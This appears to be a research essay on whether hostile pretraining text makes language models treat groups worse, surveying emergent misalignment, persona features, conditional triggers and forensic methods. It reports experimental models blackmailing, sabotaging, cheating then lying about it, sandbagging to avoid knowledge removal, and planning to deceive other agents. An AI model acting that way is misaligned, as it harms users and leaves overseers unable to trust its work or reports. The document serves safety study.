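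Anthropic's research on its own models supports this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which Claude could blackmail an engineer or sabotage research to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think Claude's safety training at the time hardly covered situations where a model acts on its own using tools, so Claude acted the way its pretraining text had led it to expect an AI to act. They suspect that much of the text behind this expectation was science fiction.

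They then further trained models on stories about AI behaving well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. Adding stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about the situations in the test. Their models were probably far smaller than Anthropic's, and many of the words in their stories described plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories also included the AI's reasons for its actions. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

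### How much survives later training

The misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' models stayed roughly at their post-training levels after another 728 million tokens of training on ordinary quizzes and Python exercises. An earlier post about the work, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, had reported that further training moved the models back towards their rates before post-training, but the revised paper did not find this.

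OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a weaker effect from the same synthetic documents after more demanding training. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another copy on as many tokens of misaligned ones. It then trained both with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The copies still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less. They showed no consistent difference on more realistic tests in chat or in tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so that can't be what removed the effect.

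This is the best evidence against applying the 6.9-billion-parameter results to commercial models. It suggests that a large effect on two-option questions may come with little change in the work a model does. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's result outright, because Anthropic used different documents and then rewarded harmless behaviour in later training.

A few contrary examples in post-training can also reverse behaviour that a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164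 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. But in conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as much as before.

If hostility works the same way, a small amount of post-training on fair or unfair treatment could override the opposite attitude in the pretraining corpus. Asking a model what it thinks of a group might not reveal the change.

Pretraining on a better corpus also didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and no corpus made a model consistently more resistant than the others. After the medical training, the model pretrained on the filtered corpus said, when asked about gender roles, that men have a natural advantage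 and should make most decisions.

That answer is hostile to women, but it doesn't show where the hostility came from. The four corpora differed in their text about AI but had much the same text about women. A corpus with less contempt for women might have produced a different answer, but nobody has trained a model on one.

### Training on compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a model an attitude towards a class of beings, a task closer to teaching hostility towards a group. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that associate concern for animals with good results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested the models on 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate a colony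 of foxes, and used a language model to judge whether the answers considered the animals' interests.

| Later training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the copy trained on documents no longer scored higher than the copy trained on answers. This doesn't mean the attitude had disappeared, because both copies had learned from text in favour of animals. They had also seen different amounts of it, with 5.12 million tokens in the documents and 0.19 million in the answers. The scores also partly reflect how well a model answers questions at all, since ordinary instruction tuning raised the base version of Llama from about 10% to between 17% and 20% without any training on compassion.

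What survived is easier to judge by comparison with a model trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh produced those documents in the same way and chose the subject for its similar political leaning. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal welfare model scored 55.7% and the urban density model 44.8%. An attitude learned from fewer than 3,000 documents was therefore still visible, although 5,000 examples is very little post-training by commercial standards.

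The model also became more compassionate towards people, although the training documents were not about them. If hostility spreads in the same way, text attacking one group might make a model harsher towards others. This is only a guess, since the result concerns compassion, not hostility. Ordinary post-training would probably weaken hostility more than compassion, because it rewards kindness.

### Text about the actor and text about the target

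A story about a treacherous AI differs from a newspaper article attacking a minority in who the hostile actor is. In the story it is an AI, so a model prompted as an AI can do what the character did. In the article it is the journalist, and the minority is the target. An assistant that learns only what the article says about the minority has acquired an association. To treat members of the minority badly out of the journalist's hostility, it would also have to adopt the journalist's persona while doing its own job.

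Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents saying that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals with documents that argued for animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents that mentioned AI made the model noticeably more compassionate. Text about a target therefore seems less effective when it doesn't describe how an assistant behaves.

Models can also learn misbehavior from stories about humans. One experiment in *Story Imprinting* used training stories about human helpers who became harmful after someone insulted them. The assistant then did the same. It gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message. If an insult can trigger harmful help, the name of a group might too. Stories about clerks or doctors who serve one group badly would then be more dangerous than newspaper columns, because the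 assistant's role is more like a clerk's or doctor's than a columnist's.

Baines and colleagues also found that a model learned less from descriptions of a behavior than from examples of it. Post-training demonstrated only five of the seven rules in their charter. The large model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone follow them. Hostile writing about a group would probably have a limited effect for the same reason, since it seldom shows anyone doing a job badly for the group's members.

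Pretraining text may also lead to hostility more directly, without a hostile author. A model that believes a group is dishonest might treat its members with suspicion, as a cautious person would. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested this with documents about people who use AI chatbots. Copies of Qwen3-32B were trained on matched sets of 12,358 documents describing the same tasks. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them.

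The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. It was also slightly less helpful with those requests. In a game where a player sends money and hopes to get some back, it sent $7.30 to a person with a record of generosity but $3.70 to a chatbot user with the same record. The copy trained on documents about helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. Text about users therefore caused the model to treat them worse. This group is unusual because it includes everyone who talks to the model, and the experiment further trained an existing assistant. Still, the model's beliefs shifted clearly even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text.

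The model also came to behave like the people it had read about, so suspicion doesn't fully explain the results. It helped more with malicious requests. In a simulated fishery, where it shared a lake with four other AI agents, it took too many fish and wrote private plans to mislead the others. These plans look more like knowing harm than anything in the studies of real groups does. But the other agents weren't the people described in the documents, and the model had been told to maximise its own income, so it wasn't harming a group against a user's wishes.

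Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI. It agreed with only 7.8% of the claims about exploitative users, and it rarely planned to deceive the other fishers. Training on text about bad AI evidently has different effects from training on text about bad people, so we can't assume that the results of *Alignment Pretraining* also hold for hostility toward groups.

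### An experiment with an invented group

Nobody has yet pretrained matched models on corpora that differ only in their hostility to one group. Tice and colleagues' design would suit this well. The group should be invented, as Baines and colleagues' shipping business was, so that the model has no earlier associations with it. A second invented group would serve as a comparison. With X as the group under attack and Y as the comparison, four corpora would separate the possible routes:

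| Corpus | What it adds about X | What it adds about Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary reports | Ordinary reports |
| Hostile authors | News and commentary that insult X | Ordinary reports |
| Bad reputation | Calm reports that members of X often cheat | Ordinary reports |
| Bad service | Stories in which helpers and AI assistants do poor work for X | Ordinary reports |

The second corpus is the closest to real hostile news. Researchers would use the third to test for suspicion when there is no angry author to imitate. The fourth includes an actor, which most hostile writing lacks. All four models would then get the same post-training, which would mention neither group, and researchers would test each model before and after it.

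The main test would give the models the same simple tasks for clients from each group, such as short programs with hidden tests. If X and Y stand for the share of tasks a model gets right for each group, the effect of the hostile text is

effect = (Y − X) with the hostile corpus − (Y − X) with the neutral corpus

Subtracting the neutral result removes any difference caused by the names themselves. If the models normally get 80% of the tasks right, we would need about 2,100 tasks for each group and model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The tasks would have to be easy enough for models of this size.

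Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000, so four would cost about $140,000. Training a second set with the roles of X and Y swapped would double that but help show whether a difference came from the text or from chance in a single training run. A pilot using continued pretraining would be much cheaper, but the 74% result shows that it could badly overstate the effect.

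The share of hostile text also matters. One percent of a corpus is a lot for a single group, so a version with 0.1% would be more realistic. Even then, the training data would contain no text by the invented group's members, friends or defenders, as it does for most real groups.

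## Narrow fine-tuning that makes a model broadly hostile

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for R1's insecure code was emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. Most research on the effect uses fine-tuning, which here means further training of a finished assistant on a small dataset. This research can't show what pretraining does by itself, but it gives the most detailed account so far of how something a model learned in pretraining can turn into harmful behaviour.

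### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the effect by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for short programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised someone who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

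Such answers made up about 20% of the replies to eight selected questions and about 6% of the replies to a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but had fixed the larger set in advance. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate. The original GPT-4o had the same pretraining and almost never gave such answers, so the fine-tuning must have caused the change.

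Fine-tuning on two control datasets did not make the models broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. The second control is more informative about the cause because its code was identical to the original. Betley and colleagues suggest that a teacher's request explains the code without implying that whoever wrote it had bad intentions.

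They also trained a model on data that had insecure code when the request included a certain cue and secure code when it didn't. That model was misaligned only on questions with the cue.

Praise for the Nazis is hostile text, the second of the four levels. None of these tests compared the model's work for different groups, so they don't show that it treats any group worse. The model rated its own code 15 out of 100 for security and its own alignment 40, which hints at knowing harm. But a rating given afterwards doesn't show that the model represented the security hole as unwanted while writing the program.

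The effect is also less general than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open models, with two runs each. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, both very large, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. Before becoming misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding skill, so stopping the training early could usually prevent it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in the newer Qwen3.5-397B, which is also very large. Smaller models can become misaligned too when trained on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice instead of code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time from four such models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

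### A feature for a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for what the fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm. The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed some of its pretraining data, because they expected the important features to form in pretraining.

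They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they added each one to the activity of the original GPT-4o and checked its answers for malice. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, after setting a limit on how many answers could become incoherent.

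Adding the strongest of the ten features made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, although it had never been trained on the bad advice. Subtracting that feature from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. This is good causal evidence because the researchers changed only the feature, not the training or the prompts.

Wang and colleagues interpreted the feature by searching a public collection of web text for passages that activated it strongly. These were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, and others involve fiction. The malicious answers may therefore come as much from jokes and stories as from sincere hatred. None of the ten labels mentions an ethnic or religious group.

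Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models, including two more closely related to group hostility. The strongest feature in Llama 3.1 8B is labeled "Propagandistic Praise", and adding it made about 25% of the model's answers misaligned. The strongest in Gemma 2 9B is labeled "Prescriptive Gender Morality", and adding it made 35% of answers misaligned. The labels come largely from automatic descriptions, so they are only a rough guide to what the features represent.

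Next they searched a million web documents for text that activated these harmful features. They found villains from fiction, accounts of domination and abuse, and many blogs and opinion posts on political or morally charged topics. They used these documents as a substitute because the models' real pretraining data is secret. Finding a document that activates a feature doesn't prove that such documents created it.

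Their last experiment is the most relevant to pretraining text. They fine-tuned three of the models on documents from this search, lightly cleaned and paired with a suitable request. The human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had a language model write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. The model that reached 10.4% had a rate of 4.0% when trained on answers inspired by random documents, so the villainous content accounted for some of the misalignment.

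This is evidence against the simplest fear, that training on hostile web pages is enough to make a finished assistant hostile. It isn't decisive, because 500 or 1,000 documents at the end of training are very different from millions spread through pretraining.

### What kind of author would write this

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation with their persona selection model, in which post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining. For a training example with request x and answer y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Under the model, training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. They compare the teaching control to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, rather than learning to bully as a child praised for real bullying would.

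A simplified calculation shows how weak evidence could add up. Suppose that the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious rather than careful, and that a malicious author is twice as likely to write each insecure program. After n independent examples, the odds are

odds = (1 / 1,000) × 2ⁿ

and after ten examples they are about even. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both authors would be equally likely to write it. The factor would be 1 instead of 2, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000.

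Real models don't follow this formula closely. It implies certainty about the persona after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o gave malicious answers only about 6% of the time on the larger set of questions. This may be partly because careless programmers, as well as malicious ones, write insecure code. The persona account must also explain why the open models learned nearly all of the coding skill before their other answers changed.

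Harmless data can have a similar effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete names of American birds from an 1838 book. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention its statement that the United States has 38 states. The bird names contained nothing about states, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about the period.

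Another experiment in the same work used Hitler, a persona known for hatred of a group. The training data included 90 questions with answers that matched his biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an answer in the same unusual format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that when asked for its name in this format, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions in that format, but behaved normally without it.

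Millions of people like Wagner's music, and liking it is not a sign of antisemitism. The facts point to Hitler only in combination, and the model learned about his views mainly in pretraining. This is a clear case of a few innocent details making a model adopt a hostile character it had already learned. The test questions didn't measure how the model treated Jewish users, though, so the result doesn't show that it treated them worse.

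### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

Standard tests might miss hostility toward one group, because it would appear only when that group came up. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and found misalignment on their test questions once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature had already become more active when 5% of the examples were bad. Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can behave badly below such thresholds if a question resembles the bad part of its training data.

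A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were safe, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The teaching control also caused more misalignment than it had first seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. One such answer, to a question about gender roles, was "Women belong in the kitchen." The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

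Adding good data can make the problem worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, repeated the bird experiment with Qwen3-8B and put the name Michael before each request for an old bird name. After training on 600 of these examples alone, the model answered like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked the same questions and got modern names. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

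They explain this with a regression model, and a small version of it shows the idea. Suppose the model can attribute the old-fashioned style either to the task, with weight a, or to the name Michael, with weight b, and the task is three times as prominent as the name. With only the old bird names, the task and the name always occur together, so the training requires

3a + b = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, but training tends toward small weights, and the pair with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. When Michael asks about something other than birds, only b contributes, so the style is weak. The modern names add a second requirement, 3a = 0, because the task now also appears without the style. Now a must be 0 and b must be 1, so the name alone produces the full style.

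The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a task's grading criterion, under a prompt that asked for cheating. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the cheating prompt, about the same as before training. When 80% of the examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the cheating prompt but didn't change under the ordinary one.

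If the name Michael were replaced with the name of a group, this would be conditional hostility. Text in which helpers serve one group badly and everyone else well would have the right structure, and the good service could strengthen the link between the bad service and the group. Anyone who tested the bad examples separately might find them harmless. But the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the bad ones in task and format, and unrelated conversations weakened it. It also needed enough bad examples, since 100 old bird names instead of 600 produced a rate of only 7.7% in another model. Newspaper articles that insult a group don't contain matched examples of work for different clients, so it is uncertain whether ordinary pretraining text ever provides this contrast.

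### From bad acts to dislike, and from dislike to bad acts

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to express malicious opinions. CrowdStrike hypothesizes the reverse, that a model's negative attitude toward Falun Gong or the Uyghurs leads it to write insecure code for them. Evidence of emergent misalignment therefore does not support CrowdStrike's hypothesis.

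Suppose 10,000 programmers work for clients from some group, and 1,000 of them dislike the group. Ten of those 1,000 sabotage their programs, and so does one of the other 9,000. A programmer who sabotaged the work is then 91% likely (10 out of 11) to dislike the group, but a programmer who dislikes the group is only 1% likely to sabotage the work. A model that had learned these proportions would confidently infer hostility from sabotage but would almost never infer sabotage from hostility.

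Models can make the second inference about fictional people. Marks and colleagues quote a story completed by a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. In the model's ending, he hides his motive and does the task badly, writing a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. But the model was describing a character, and its own work on the story was fine.

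A few experiments test parts of the second direction in the model's own behaviour. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which human helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. The model then chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. The implied dislike made the model less willing to choose spreadsheet work, even though no helper in the stories refused or did the job badly. The dislike was of a task rather than people, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model's spreadsheets got worse.

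An experiment with insulted helpers in the same work gave a stronger result about harm. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories showed a helper turning harmful, yet GPT-4.1 later gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. But those 100 stories showed the harmful act, so the model didn't have to infer that resentment leads to sabotage.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, come closest to linking hostile text with bad code. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on either toxic or harmless online comments, then had them solve short Python exercises and counted the flaws that automatic tools reported. The flaw rate rose by 34% after toxic comments and by 16%, nearly half as much, after harmless ones, while the programs worked as well as before. The tools also report general errors that have little to do with security. More importantly for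 CrowdStrike's hypothesis, the exercises named no client, so the code got worse regardless of who it was for.

The best evidence for the second direction is still the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which training on documents about exploitative chatbot users made a model distrust its users and help them slightly less. But the model mostly responded with suspicion rather than careless or sabotaged work. No experiment has yet shown that training on text that disparages a particular group makes a model do worse technical work for that group.

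The hypothesis needs several steps, and each would need its own test.

| Step | What an experiment would have to show |
|---|---|
| The model links the group with something bad | The link is stronger than for an equally unfamiliar group |
| The assistant adopts the dislike as its own | It appears in the assistant's behaviour, beyond an ability to report what others think |
| The dislike lowers the quality of its work | Programs for the group fail more often on the same tasks, and less often when researchers suppress the dislike inside the model |
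| The effect is specific to the group | Work for other clients doesn't get worse |

The last step is a problem for a simple version of CrowdStrike's explanation. Ordinary emergent misalignment makes a model worse in general, but R1's code was nearly as secure as the Western model's in the same test when the prompt was plain. For the explanation to hold, R1 would have to be misaligned only in some contexts, as the models trained on fish recipes were.

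### What pretraining supplies and later training selects

The bird-name result suggests another version of the hypothesis. If DeepSeek trained R1 to give the government's answers on Chinese politics, that training may have taught the model to write like someone who holds official views in general, including on subjects the training never covered. Contempt for Falun Gong could be one of those views. This would explain refusals and hostile remarks better than it would explain insecure code, since a government spokesman who despised a client would probably refuse the work or denounce them. Nobody has tested whether R1 learned such a persona.

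If DeepSeek's political training brought out a hostile character that R1 had learned in pretraining, the case would belong under unintended spread. The hostility would not have come purely from pretraining, even if every hostile idea came from news articles in the pretraining data, because the assistant might never have expressed those ideas without the political training. It would be equally misleading to say that DeepSeek taught R1 to despise Falun Gong, since post-training would have selected a character that R1 had already learned.

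Emergent misalignment has the same two parts. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature with an autoencoder trained on pretraining text. The original GPT-4o already had this feature but didn't give malicious answers until fine-tuning activated it. Further fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the malicious answers. The misalignment doesn't seem to depend on safety training, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned about as much as the normal one after the same fine-tuning on bad advice.

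Vetter and colleagues suggest that their artificial questions and answers worked because they connected an existing persona to the role of assistant, which raw web pages failed to do. If this is right, hostile text in a corpus creates a risk that may stay hidden until later training or a prompt makes that connection. A prompt can make that connection on its own, and in that case pretraining would be the only training the model needed to express hostility.

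Removing the villains from the corpus might leave later training with no villain to select. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to test this. Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus gave no consistent protection against emergent misalignment, but they had removed text about AI and left in the human villains.

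## How to trace hostile behaviour to its cause

In the earlier example of the two websites, an assistant builds a sound payment site for most clients but leaves the passwords unprotected when the client is a religious movement that much of its training text insults. To explain this, an investigator has to find out whether the difference in quality is real, why the model behaves this way, at which stage of training it learned to, and from which documents. The order matters because a search for the responsible documents always returns a ranked list, even when the difference is only noise.

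### Is the gap real?

The investigator needs several hundred small tasks with hidden tests for both function and security. Only the client changes from one version of a task to the next. A prompt with no client is a poor baseline, since any added text can disturb a model. Better comparisons are:

- a gardening club, described in as many words as the movement
- an obscure movement that the corpus hardly mentions
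- several groups that the corpus insults just as much, but that the developer has no political reason to treat differently
- a government ministry, which is politically sensitive but gets mostly favourable coverage

If the model writes worse code for all the groups insulted in the corpus, the insults are a more likely cause than the developer's politics. If it also writes worse code for the ministry, it is probably reacting to sensitive subjects, whether or not the corpus is hostile to them.

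Because every client gets the same tasks, the investigator can compare them task by task. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, the model writes flawed code for both the movement and the gardening club on 70, for the movement alone on 60, and for the club alone on 30. The flaw rates are 26% and 20%. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a z of about 2.3, but only the 90 tasks with different results carry information about the gap, and they give

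z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

The difference matters once there are many groups. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Bonferroni's correction raises the required z from 1.96 to about 2.9, which only the task-by-task result passes. Alternatively, the investigator can use the 500 tasks only to find the group with the largest gap, then test that group alone on new tasks, with no correction. The gap will usually shrink on the new tasks, because chance probably enlarged it in the first round.

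The investigator needs to test the grader separately, and can do so by replacing the gardening club's name with the movement's in programs the model wrote for the club, then having the grader score them again. The code is otherwise identical, so any consistent drop in the scores comes from the grader.

### Why does the model do it?

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call this part of the work model forensics. Kroiz and Singh also tried and failed to replicate CrowdStrike's result. The paper's motivating example is a coding agent that puts a bug in the program meant to monitor it. The agent could be sabotaging its overseers or it could be confused, and each explanation needs a different remedy.

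Researchers begin by reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses. The reasoning that precedes the unprotected site might contain contempt for the movement, doubts about whether the work is legal, or an assumption that a small religious group wants something simple. It might also not mention the client at all.

However, a model's stated reasons can be misleading, as one of their tests shows. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers call whistleblowing. When they asked it to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in 97% of cases and human rights in 72%. Yet telling the model that investors faced no financial harm lowered whistleblowing only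 to about 55%, while removing the ethical problem lowered it to 35%.

Singh and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changing one fact in the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. For the payment site, a useful change is to make the client a group of former members who campaign against the movement. A model that is hostile to the movement should not do worse work for its opponents, while a model that becomes cautious whenever the subject comes up should do worse work for both clients. Adding a well-written, secure function to the prompt would test another explanation, that the movement's name leads the model to imitate poor code.

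### Causes that hide behind stronger ones

Changing one fact at a time can miss a real cause. When Singh and colleagues moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, whistleblowing fell from 65% to 59%, which was not a significant change. They then removed the model's other main reasons to warn investors, including a note that the company had described its client vaguely. After that, the same swap lowered whistleblowing from 19% to 3%.

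A simple rule can account for both results. Suppose each reason can trigger a warning independently, and the mention of Myanmar does so in 15% of runs. In the original test, the other reasons already trigger a warning in 59% of runs, so the mention of Myanmar can matter only in the remaining 41% and adds about 6 points. When the other reasons trigger a warning in only 3% of runs, it adds about 15. However, the rule doesn't fit the result with the note about the vague description left in. There, the swap lowered whistleblowing by 5 points, from 18% to 13%, while the rule predicts a drop of about 13 points.

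The same thing can happen with code. If including the movement's name introduces flaws into one in ten programs that would otherwise be sound, the share of flawed programs rises by 8 percentage points on tasks where 20% are flawed anyway, but by only 1.5 points where 85% are. The investigator should therefore use tasks that the model usually gets right, and repeat the important swaps after removing other causes of flaws.

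A change can also alter more than the investigator intended. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at finding a secret number. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5% when the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of an evaluation. But the casual version also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Replacing a persecuted movement with a gardening club has a similar problem, because it also changes how much privacy the members need.

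Much of this work can be automated. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent investigates odd behaviour by running 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and repeated responses. A second agent, given tools for reading the model's internal activity, was no better at predicting which edits would change the behaviour than an agent that saw only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for elaborate deception. Even so, internal activity that looks like contempt would be weak evidence that contempt caused the unprotected passwords. The investigator would have to suppress that activity and see whether the code improved.

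### Mistakes and knowing violations

The assistant could have left the passwords unprotected by mistake, or it could have done harm knowingly, which is the fourth level. An easy first check is to show the assistant the site, say that someone else built it, and ask for a security review. If it can't find the flaw, it probably left it by mistake. If it finds the flaw at once, it knew enough to avoid it, but it may not have used that knowledge while writing the site.

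In the secret-number test, the model's account of its cheating depended heavily on how it was questioned. Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to work out the number from unreliable hints, but it often read the answer from a file. When Singh and colleagues asked it afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they asked it to judge the same kind of transcript as an outsider, it never called the solution legitimate. In a mock audit, it falsely described an honest method in 4 of 20 cases. The lies suggest that the model could recognise the cheating as something to hide, but it told them afterwards, so they don't establish what it represented while it was cheating.

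A better test gives the model a chance to hide what it did. For example, the assistant could choose which parts of the site a reviewer will check. If it steered reviewers away from the password page only when that page had a security flaw and the site was for the movement, this would be strong evidence that it was knowingly causing harm.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Model Incrimination*, which uses the same approach in six test environments, concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer options that take less effort. The paper finds no good evidence that the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes, but warns that flaws in the tests limit confidence in this finding. A model might fail to hide its actions because it suspects it is being tested or doesn't understand that it could hide them.

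### Whether the method can find a model guilty

Most of these investigations have ended with a fairly harmless explanation, and critics have asked whether the method can produce any other result. The dispute centres on a mathematics test in which DeepSeek-R1 deliberately did badly. According to a document in the test, a model scoring above 50% would have knowledge removed instead of being released. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour nearly disappeared when Singh and colleagues made it clearer that the user wasn't asking for a low score. They concluded that R1 had been confused about what the user wanted. The same edits had the same effect on OpenAI's o3.

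One critic replied that some combination of edits will almost always make bad behaviour disappear, so an investigator can always find an innocent explanation. The critic also pointed to other experiments in which confusion did not explain o3's behaviour. The researchers answered that they had meant their edits to affect only the confusion, rather than trying edits until one worked. They had excluded edits that told the model not to underperform, and had developed the edits on R1 before trying them once on o3. They conceded that they had not investigated o3 rigorously and should have discussed the conflicting results.

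This is a good answer to the charge of looking for an excuse, but it doesn't show that the method would recognise a guilty model. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure R1's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, and in many of these it acknowledged the sentence but found a reason to disregard it. The researchers conclude that the edit failed to remove the confusion, but the result could also be a sign that R1 had learned to seek release.

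Testing the method on models with a known hidden behaviour would help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked directly. Some have secret geopolitical loyalties, which is fairly close to hostility toward a group. The investigator of the payment site could fix the tests in advance and run them on the suspect model, a model trained to sabotage work for some group, and a clean model, without knowing which was which. If the tests found nothing wrong with the model trained to sabotage, finding nothing wrong with the suspect model would be weak evidence that it had no hidden hostility.

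### Which stage of training is responsible

To find which training stage caused the hostile behaviour, an investigator needs to compare related models. A base model and its tuned version should both get the same unfinished document, such as a program file with the client's name at the top. The investigator can then also test the finished assistant in its normal chat format.

| Comparison | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
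|---|---|---|
| Base model and its tuned version | If the base model already has the gap, pretraining is enough to produce it | If only the tuned version has the gap, whether post-training created it or brought out something latent |
| Several assistants built from one base | Differences between them come from post-training | If all of them have the gap, whether it comes from the base or from fine-tuning data they share |
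| Distilled model and the model it started from | Whether training on the teacher's answers added the gap | Where the teacher learned it |
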